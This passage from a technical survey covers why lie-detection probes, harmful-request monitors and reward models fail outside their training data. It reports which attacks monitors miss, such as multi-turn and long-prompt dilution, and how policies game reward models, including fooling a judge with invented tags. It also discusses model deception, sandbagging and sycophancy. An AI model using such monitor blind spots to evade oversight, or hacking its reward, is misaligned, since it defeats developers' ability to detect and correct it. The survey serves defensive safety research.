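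### Training on one kind of lie

The kind of lie in a probe's training data also affects its results. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on outright fabrications and tested them on four other kinds of deception by Mistral Small. The table gives results for logistic regression at an early layer and a deeper one, with the alarm threshold at a probability of 0.5.

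| Test | AUC, early | AUC, deep | Lies missed, early | Lies missed, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user that the model is, say, human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 9% | 1% |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 4% | 24% |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 99% | 100% |

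The paper doesn't give false-alarm rates, but its other figures imply a minimum. If a probe catches a share T of the lies and has a false-alarm rate of F, its AUC is at least T·(1 − F). On the multiple-choice questions, the deeper probe caught 76% of lies with an AUC of 0.31, so it must have raised false alarms on at least 1 − 0.31/0.76, or about 59%, of the honest answers. Even on the first test, where it caught 99% of the lies, its false-alarm rate was at least 15% by the same formula.

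In the last test, the probe scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way to a fabrication. The compliance experiment suggests that the probe could also be using a shortcut whose correlation with lying has reversed, as the correlation between colour and label does in Colored MNIST. A false denial of dangerous knowledge is also a cautious answer, and the probe may have learned to associate caution with honesty.

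The researchers also compared probes trained on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three. The best training set depended on the test and the layer, but it was never the mixture. If every training set had 1,000 examples, the mixture contained only about a third as many of each type as the single-type sets, which may account for some of its weakness. They ran no significance tests on these differences.

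### Consistency instead of labels

One response to these failures is to stop using labels, since labels can carry a dataset's shortcuts, and search for a direction that behaves as truth should. Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They add "Yes" to a question to make x⁺ and "No" to make x⁻, and fit a probe that gives each version a probability p of being true. The loss is

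[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is lowest when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages answering 0.5 to everything, which would satisfy the first. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. According to *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers.

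But other features are consistent under negation as well. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that for any yes-or-no feature of a question, some probe that reads this feature has the lowest possible CCS loss. For example, a probe can give the "Yes" version 1 and the "No" version 0 for every question about animals, and do the opposite for all other questions. Its loss is zero, although it contains no information about the answers. A linear probe can't represent every such rule, so what CCS finds depends on which consistent feature stands out most in the activations. In the paper's experiments, CCS sometimes found a feature other than knowledge.

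The most prominent difference between x⁺ and x⁻ is usually the word "Yes" or "No". CCS removes it by standardising the two sets of activations separately. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) recasts the search as an eigenvalue problem to find directions along which the two versions of a question differ unusually strongly relative to the overall variation in the activations. This makes the calculation more transparent, but the method still favours whatever varies most within the pairs.

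EleutherAI, a research group, added paraphrases in a method called VINC. It looks for a direction along which scores vary a lot, a statement and its negation get opposite scores, and paraphrases get similar ones. Paraphrasing can expose a probe that relies on wording, so requiring similar scores for paraphrases should help against that shortcut. It can't rule out the animal probe, because a paraphrase of a question about animals is still about animals. Something else, such as a few labelled items, has to tie the score to the right substance.

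### Choosing directions and erasing them

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, kept the labels but restricted the directions the probe could use. They trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-played deception and tested them on reports about insider trading and on sandbagging. They found the 100 directions along which the training activations vary most (the principal components), then searched for a small set of them on which a probe trained on role-play would do well in the new setting.

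| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

About 15 components were enough to nearly match a probe trained on the test data. The activations therefore contained the needed information, but the original probe weighted the wrong parts of them. Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same for image networks. But the search used labelled test examples, so this row is a case of test-environment validation.

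The second row uses no test data. A language model read the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast, and rated how well it would carry over to other settings. The probe used the 19 components with the highest rating. This closed 78% of the gap to the third row on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations. The language model's ratings therefore supplied some of the information that the source dataset lacked, although this result covers only one model and one training set.

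Concept erasure works in the other direction, by removing a feature that the probe should ignore. Joshi and colleagues did this for punctuation and word overlap. In each round of iterative null-space projection (INLP), a linear classifier with weights w learns to predict the feature, and the method removes its direction from every activation vector:

x′ = x − (w·x)w/‖w‖².

If the directions for style and truth are at right angles, removing style does not shorten the shift that truth produces. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, removing style shortens that shift to 0.8 of its length. The loss can be worse when style and truth are correlated in the data, because the style classifier will then use truth to predict style, and INLP will erase part of it.

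Moustafa and colleagues applied INLP to deception itself to see how concentrated the signal was. On the first test in their table, its AUC was 0.74 at the early layer and 0.82 at the deeper one, both only 0.02 below ordinary logistic regression. They take this as a sign that information about deception is spread over many directions. If information about style is equally spread out, erasing a few directions won't remove it. Another of their probes used a two-dimensional space that separates truth from whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. It raised the AUC on the gender test from 0.56 to 0.61 at the deeper layer, but still scored only 0.15 on dangerous knowledge.

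### Is there one direction to find?

All these methods assume that some direction has the same meaning in every setting. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, found encouraging evidence that this holds for truth. They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors in mathematics whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could still recover the correct answer then, even for problems harder than those the probes were trained on. The role-play results of von Klinski and colleagues provide similar evidence.

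The evidence for a single deception direction is weaker. Natarajan and colleagues' 16 targeted probes fell into four groups with similar scores, one of which contained a single probe. Yoo and Skapars found only five components that were useful for more than one of the three test datasets. Poor transfer alone doesn't rule out a shared direction, since a probe can miss one by relying on a shortcut.

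Even if each type of deception has its own direction, one probe can cover them all by summing the directions, but it will detect each type less accurately. Suppose each type shifts the activations by 3 along a separate direction, with noise of standard deviation 1 along every direction. A probe that uses only the right direction has an AUC of 0.98. If a probe sums ten directions, the shift is still 3, but the noise has a standard deviation of √10, and the AUC falls to 0.75. A universal probe could therefore be mediocre even though every type of deception is easy to detect separately.

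Natarajan et al. and Moustafa et al. both suggest combining specialised probes. A monitor that flags a response whenever any probe fires would miss fewer lies but raise more false alarms. Ten independent probes, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would together flag almost 10% of honest responses.

Researchers also define a probe's target differently. Natarajan and colleagues want a probe that does not flag harmless role-play, while von Klinski and colleagues want one that flags false statements in role-play, and no direction can do both.

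### Varied training data in a deployed probe

Kramár and colleagues report false alarms and missed attacks for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on ordinary requests, attacks, harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and conversations with several turns. The long test prompts contained whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The first table gives the false alarm rates as percentages.

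| Monitor | Ordinary coding requests | Harmless security questions | Harmless security conversations | Long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0 | 16.8 | 75.4 | 13.6 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 10.1 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 1.2 |
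| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3 | 14.1 | 19.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the text | 0.2 | 6.7 | 13.1 | 0.2 |

The second gives misses in per cent.

| Monitor | Short attacks | Attacks over several turns | Attacks in long prompts | Attacks in known jailbreak wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 63.3 | 99.1 | 70.5 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
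| Attention probe | 10.0 | 35.9 | 87.9 | 2.4 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 29.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Selected probe | 8.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6 | 13.5 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the text | 16.0 | 20.9 | 13.4 | 10.6 |

The averaging probe misses nearly every attack in a long prompt because the harmless text dilutes the signal. If 200 tokens of an attack score +5 each and 900,000 tokens of code score −1 each, the average is −0.999. Using the highest token score avoids the dilution, but every additional token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing one, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens is flagged 0.1% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. One of the paper's maximum-score probes missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of the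 long harmless ones.

Adding long prompts to the training data reduced the attention probe's misses on them from 87.9% to 1.3%, with 1.2% false alarms, but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe did almost as well after training only on short prompts. It takes a weighted average of token scores within each ten-token window and keeps the highest average. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization needs both varied data and a suitable probe design.

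The selected probe still missed a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included similar conversations. The false-alarm rates for harmless conversations are imprecise. They are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test had only 61 such conversations. The gap in false alarms between the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash may therefore amount to five conversations.

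### Monitors that read the text

A language model that reads the text can use everything it learned about harm in training, but its judgment still depends on how the text is presented, as with the guard model that gave a refusal a lower score for containing the word "unsafe". Gemini 2.5 Flash raised false alarms on 14.1% of harmless security questions but only 0.3% of ordinary coding requests, so its judgments also depend on vocabulary or topic.

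Prompt length also affects some of these monitors. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 11.4% of short attacks and 55.4% of attacks surrounded by long code. The larger Flash model missed slightly fewer attacks in long prompts than in short ones. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other instructions for the language-model monitors without a significant improvement, so rewording the instruction alone may not remove such errors.

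Flash missed about half as many multi-turn attacks as the selected probe, but more than three times as many attacks that used known jailbreak wording. The two monitors fail on different kinds of attack, which is one reason combining them helps.

### Training a model to answer both versions alike

Matched pairs can also train the language model itself. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, paired a clean prompt with a wrapped one that adds something irrelevant, such as the user's opinion or a story around a harmful request. They compared two methods:

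- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) records the model's own response to the clean prompt and fine-tunes the model to give that response to the wrapped prompt.
- Activation consistency training (ACT) penalises the squared distance between the model's activations on the wrapped prompt and its original activations on the clean one, at the final tokens that the two prompts share.

Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally. Their results on disguised harmful requests differed much more. These are the error rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in per cent:

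| Training | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1 | 11.7 |
| BCT | 5.7 | 24.5 |
| Both | 6.6 | 24.3 |

The training data probably caused BCT's extra refusals. Irpan and colleagues kept only the pairs where the model refused the clean request and answered the wrapped one, so every target response was a refusal. A model that refused all wrapped prompts would fit these pairs perfectly. Adding harmless requests in the same wrappers would rule out that solution, and the researchers expect this to help. The refusal rates come from only 191 prompts, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

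The sycophancy training has a similar gap. The user always suggested a wrong answer, so a model could do well by learning to always reject the user's suggestion. A test in which the user is sometimes right would reveal this shortcut.

Consistency training also copies whatever the model does on the clean prompt. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can make existing misalignment worse. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to attention patterns and other internal activations, and to new situations such as long, frustrating conversations. It reports competitive results in all of these situations, but enforcing consistency at a better place in the model doesn't correct bad behavior on the clean prompt.

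A developer could train a text monitor in the same way, using the monitor's verdict on a plain request as the target for disguised versions of that request. The pairs would need to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and someone would have to check the verdicts on the plain versions first.

### When some settings have better labels

Treating all settings alike can do harm if the labels are more reliable in some than in others. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in reinforcement learning. A program can check a multiple-choice answer, but an open-ended response needs a judge model, which makes more mistakes.

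They first applied V-REx, the penalty on unequal losses. For a reliable setting with loss R₁ and an unreliable one with loss R₂, the objective is

(R₁ + R₂)/2 + λ(R₁ − R₂)²/4.

The objective's derivative with respect to R₁ is ½ − λ(R₂ − R₁)/2. When λ exceeds 1/(R₂ − R₁), the derivative is negative, so the objective improves as the model gets worse in the reliable setting. With losses of 0.1 and 0.4, this happens at any λ above about 3.3.

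Anchor invariance regularization (AIR) instead penalises (R₂ − R₁)² but treats R₁ as a fixed number when computing the gradient, so the penalty can change only R₂, the value from the unreliable setting. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which Qwen 2.5 14B handled every version correctly. All three methods used the same groups of prompts for training.

| Training | Safety, familiar | Safety, new | Mathematics, familiar | Mathematics, new |
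|---|---|---|---|---|
| No invariance penalty | 71.2 | 13.7 | 64.6 | 40.7 |
| V-REx | 35.4 | 8.8 | 60.7 | 42.5 |
| AIR | 84.6 | 60.8 | 63.7 | 61.1 |

V-REx halved the score on familiar safety tasks but did little harm in mathematics, where a program could check most versions and the labels were about equally good. AIR greatly raised the score on new safety tasks, but with a different reinforcement learning algorithm it lowered the score on new mathematics tasks from 54.9% to 51.3%.

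The same approach could apply to a monitor trained with expert labels for short requests and noisy labels for long conversations. Holding the loss on the expert-labelled requests fixed would protect the monitor's accuracy on short requests. But if 30% of the conversation labels are wrong, even a perfect monitor would have a higher measured loss on conversations, and the penalty would keep pushing it to fit the wrong labels.

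## What happens when a policy is optimised against the score

In domain generalization, the test environment is unfamiliar but fixed. By contrast, when a developer trains a policy against a reward model, any presentation feature that still raises the score becomes more common in the policy's outputs, so the reward model's errors change the inputs it scores.

A fixed test can therefore miss a serious problem that appears when a policy is optimised against the reward model. On new mathematics datasets, InfoRM ranked pairs almost as accurately as a plainly trained reward model (82.5% against 83.0%), but the policy that Yang and colleagues trained against InfoRM did badly, as described earlier.

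### How a policy spends its budget

Developers often limit how far the policy π can move from the starting policy π₀. The usual measure is the KL divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = E_π[log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))],

which is in nats when the logarithm is natural. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. A budget of 8 nats therefore corresponds to picking the best of about 8,100 responses.

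Suppose the score is s + 0.1p, where s is substance and p is presentation. Under the starting policy they are independent Gaussians with mean 0, and s has standard deviation 1. Call the standard deviation of p τ. For a given budget, the policy with the highest average score reweights the starting policy's responses exponentially:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(λ(s + 0.1p)).

For Gaussians, this reweighting keeps the variances the same and shifts each mean by λ times the feature's weight times its variance. The mean of s rises by λ and the mean of p by 0.1λτ². Shifting a Gaussian's mean by δ costs δ² divided by twice its variance, so a budget of 8 nats gives

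(λ²/2) · (1 + 0.01τ²) = 8.

| | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in substance s | 3.98 | 2.83 |
| Rise in presentation p | 0.40 | 28.3 |
| Score gained from presentation | 0.04 | 2.83 |
| Share of the total gain | 1% | 50% |

The weight on presentation is 0.1 in both columns. The columns differ in how much the starting policy's responses vary in presentation, and so in how easily the policy can find extreme examples. Optimising against a score with no weight on presentation would have raised substance by 4.

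Presentation's share of the gain equals its share of the score's variance under the starting policy. This share is 0.01τ²/(1 + 0.01τ²), and a developer could estimate it before training by sampling responses to the same prompt. The two-sided test described earlier measures how much one edit changes the score, so the developer would have to multiply its result by how widely responses vary.

The calculation assumes that the features are independent and Gaussian, that the score stays linear far from the training data, and that the policy can reach the best distribution within its budget. Real optimisation is less efficient. The best of 8,100 draws from a Gaussian is about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, not 4.

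### When more optimisation makes the policy worse

In this example, substance keeps rising however large the budget, but real policies can get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised a policy against each smaller model. In what is called reward over-optimisation, the gold score rose and then fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

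With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd), reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell less.

A small change to the Gaussian example produces the same curve. Let τ be 10, and suppose that extreme presentation in either direction makes a response worse, so its true value is s − 0.002p². With a budget of K nats, optimising the score raises s by √K and p by 10√K. The average true value then changes by

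√K − 0.2K,

which is the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.2. It peaks at 6.25 nats, and at 25 nats the policy is no better than when it started. The score rises by 2√K throughout.

Gao and colleagues explain their curves in a similar way. Independent noise in the score wastes some of the optimisation, in proportion to its share of the variance, but can't by itself make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the reward model's training range. For example, answers may get better with length throughout the training data but stop improving beyond some length.

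More preference data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simple Gaussian model the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons. Their bounds imply that ten times as much data supports only about 1.2 to 2.3 more nats of optimisation. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gold score fitted √(log M) well. It fitted log M almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Their theory also uses the best possible estimate of the reward given the comparisons, in which case the gain levels off but never falls. A reward model with a shortcut doesn't have that protection.

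### Errors with heavy tails

A small KL divergence normally limits how much a policy can gain from errors in the score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection disappears if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger.

Suppose the probability that an error exceeds t is 1/t³, for t above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average score by about 15, at a cost of only

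0.01 · log(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 · log 0.99 ≈ 0.15 nats.

A policy that produces errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 responses achieves the same gain of 15 with a KL divergence of about 0.002 nats. Nearly all its responses are unchanged, so it is no more useful on average. With Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, the same gain would require more than 112 nats.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting the Rényi divergence instead, which penalises a policy more heavily for making very rare responses common. In the example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 nats for the first policy and 16.1 for the second, so it rises as the trick becomes more extreme. The paper proves that such a limit bounds the rise in the score for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, but some of the rise that remains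 may still come from presentation.

Current reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones and found score distributions that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and had to create heavy tails artificially for some of their experiments. A stronger search could find extreme scores that these tests missed.

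Even when errors have light tails, selecting for high scores can fail to improve quality if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The score has a Gaussian error with standard deviation 2 for responses within one standard deviation of average quality, and is exact for all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet selecting for ever higher scores eventually favours responses of near-average quality with large positive errors, because very good responses become rarer faster than large errors do.

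### Limiting how far the policy moves

In the first Gaussian example, a KL limit reduces the amount of optimisation but not the share that goes to presentation. With τ at 10, that share is half whether the limit is 2 nats or 8. The limit helps more when the true value eventually falls, because it can stop training near the peak. But the score doesn't show where the peak is, so choosing the limit is another model-selection problem that requires trustworthy judgements of the new policy's responses.

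In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found larger benefits when the score was easy to exploit (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). They trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems, with either a program or a small language model judging correctness. The table gives true accuracy in per cent.

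| Training | Program, 0.5B policy | Program, 1.5B policy | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No restriction | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a KL penalty, policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. The penalty kept the larger policy from collapsing. The program was much harder to fool than the judge, and with it the same penalty made the smaller policy eight points worse.

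Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients of the average score with respect to the policy's parameters. The idea is that a score which changes sharply between similar responses is probably wrong, so training should avoid sharp peaks. The method did best in all four columns. It may help less against a steady preference for length, because the score then rises gradually as responses get longer. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour regions where the score is flat but wrong.

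### Refreshing the reward model

Developers can also collect new preferences on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. In the example with the penalty for extreme presentation, p averages about 28 after 8 nats. Another unit of p then lowers the true value by about 0.11, so accurate annotators would rate further increases as worse. Few responses in the original data could show this.

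The new responses can also serve as another environment. If the policy has learned to make nearly every answer long, length no longer separates its good answers from its bad ones as it did in the original data. That difference gives the reward model some of the variation that separately collected datasets may lack.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model supplying the labels. Over-optimisation generally shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third round. Training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far worked best, possibly because the pooled data was more varied or because there was more of it. Restarting the policy from its original weights each round was the safest choice, since policies that continued from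 earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

New labels can't correct a bias that the annotators share. If annotators prefer padded answers in every round, each new reward model will learn to score those answers higher. The experiment by Wolf and colleagues couldn't reveal this problem because the gold model supplied both the labels and the final evaluation.

Gao and colleagues reach a related conclusion from their formula for reinforcement learning. If its constants stay the same and d is split equally over k rounds, refreshing raises the final gold score by βd log k. Refreshing reduces the loss described by β but doesn't change α, so it doesn't recover the optimisation wasted on ordinary noise.

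### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, or sometimes uses the lowest one. Suppose each model's weight on presentation is 0.1 plus an independent error with standard deviation 0.1. Averaging 25 models reduces the error's standard deviation to 0.02 but leaves the shared weight at 0.1.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when a policy is optimised against the average of n reward models whose errors are independent and average zero, its expected gold reward approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√n. If the models share a bias, the policy approaches the one that is optimal for the biased average.

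*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but failed to prevent several real cases of it. Its ensembles included models that differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but with extended training the reward kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics fell. Reward models trained on the same preferences are likely to share any preference for length in that data, so an ensemble is a poor substitute for removing that preference.

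### Removing a feature from the score

If the score gives a feature no weight, a policy gains nothing by changing that feature alone. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) illustrates this with a simulation in which a hidden variable, user engagement, affects both the content of a response and its length. Preferences depend only on content, which the reward model measures with noise. Ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53, so adding ten units of length raises the score by 5.3 without improving the response. A causal version of the reward model gives length a weight of about zero, and the same padding gains nothing.

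The simulation shows why the residual weight is exploitable, but it is a weak test of the remedy. It uses an adversary that adds length instead of optimising a policy, and it is built so that length has no effect on preferences. Fokoué obtains the causal model by removing whatever length predicts from both content and preference, then relating what remains of one to what remains of the other. In a linear model, this gives content the same weight as ordinary regression does. The causal score is therefore essentially the ordinary score without its length term, and someone must already know that dropping the term is right.

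Removing a feature's weight is also different from removing its correlation with the score. In the earlier Gaussian example, correctness Z and length S have a correlation of 0.6. With a budget of 8 nats, the average of each feature moves by four times its correlation with the score, measured in standard deviations:

| Score | Rise in correctness | Rise in length |
|---|---|---|
| Z + 0.5S, biased towards length | 3.8 | 3.2 |
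| Z, no weight on length | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Z − 0.6S, no correlation with length | 3.2 | 0 |

The score with no weight on length improves correctness most, but responses still get longer because the starting policy's more correct responses tend to be longer. An increase in length therefore doesn't prove reward hacking. Removing the correlation stops the increase but gives up a fifth of the possible gain in correctness. In this example, even the biased score improves correctness more than the decorrelated score does, as long as the extra length does no harm.

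Removing one shortcut also leaves more of the budget for the others. Suppose substance and two shortcuts, both presentation features, contribute equally to the score's variance. With a budget of 8 nats, each contributes 2.3 to the gain. If the developer removes one shortcut, substance and the remaining shortcut each contribute 2.8. The policy improves more in substance, but it also exploits the remaining shortcut more.

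*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In these methods, correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

A penalty can be enough even if it shrinks a feature's weight without removing it. In the example where extreme presentation lowers the true value, reducing the weight from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts presentation's share of the gain from 50% to 1%. It also moves the peak from about 6 nats to more than 30,000, far beyond the range where the simple model is credible. So for a known feature with a limited range, the remaining weight may matter less than unmeasured shortcuts.

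### Scores used for training and scores used for observation

Training a policy on the output of a probe or monitor raises the same problem. The policy can improve its score by changing whatever the probe or monitor responds to, without changing the behaviour the developer cares about. There is less pressure to exploit a score used only for observation, because the policy gets no reward for improving it. Some pressure remains if developers repeatedly use the score to choose between models, or if users adapt their requests to avoid being flagged.
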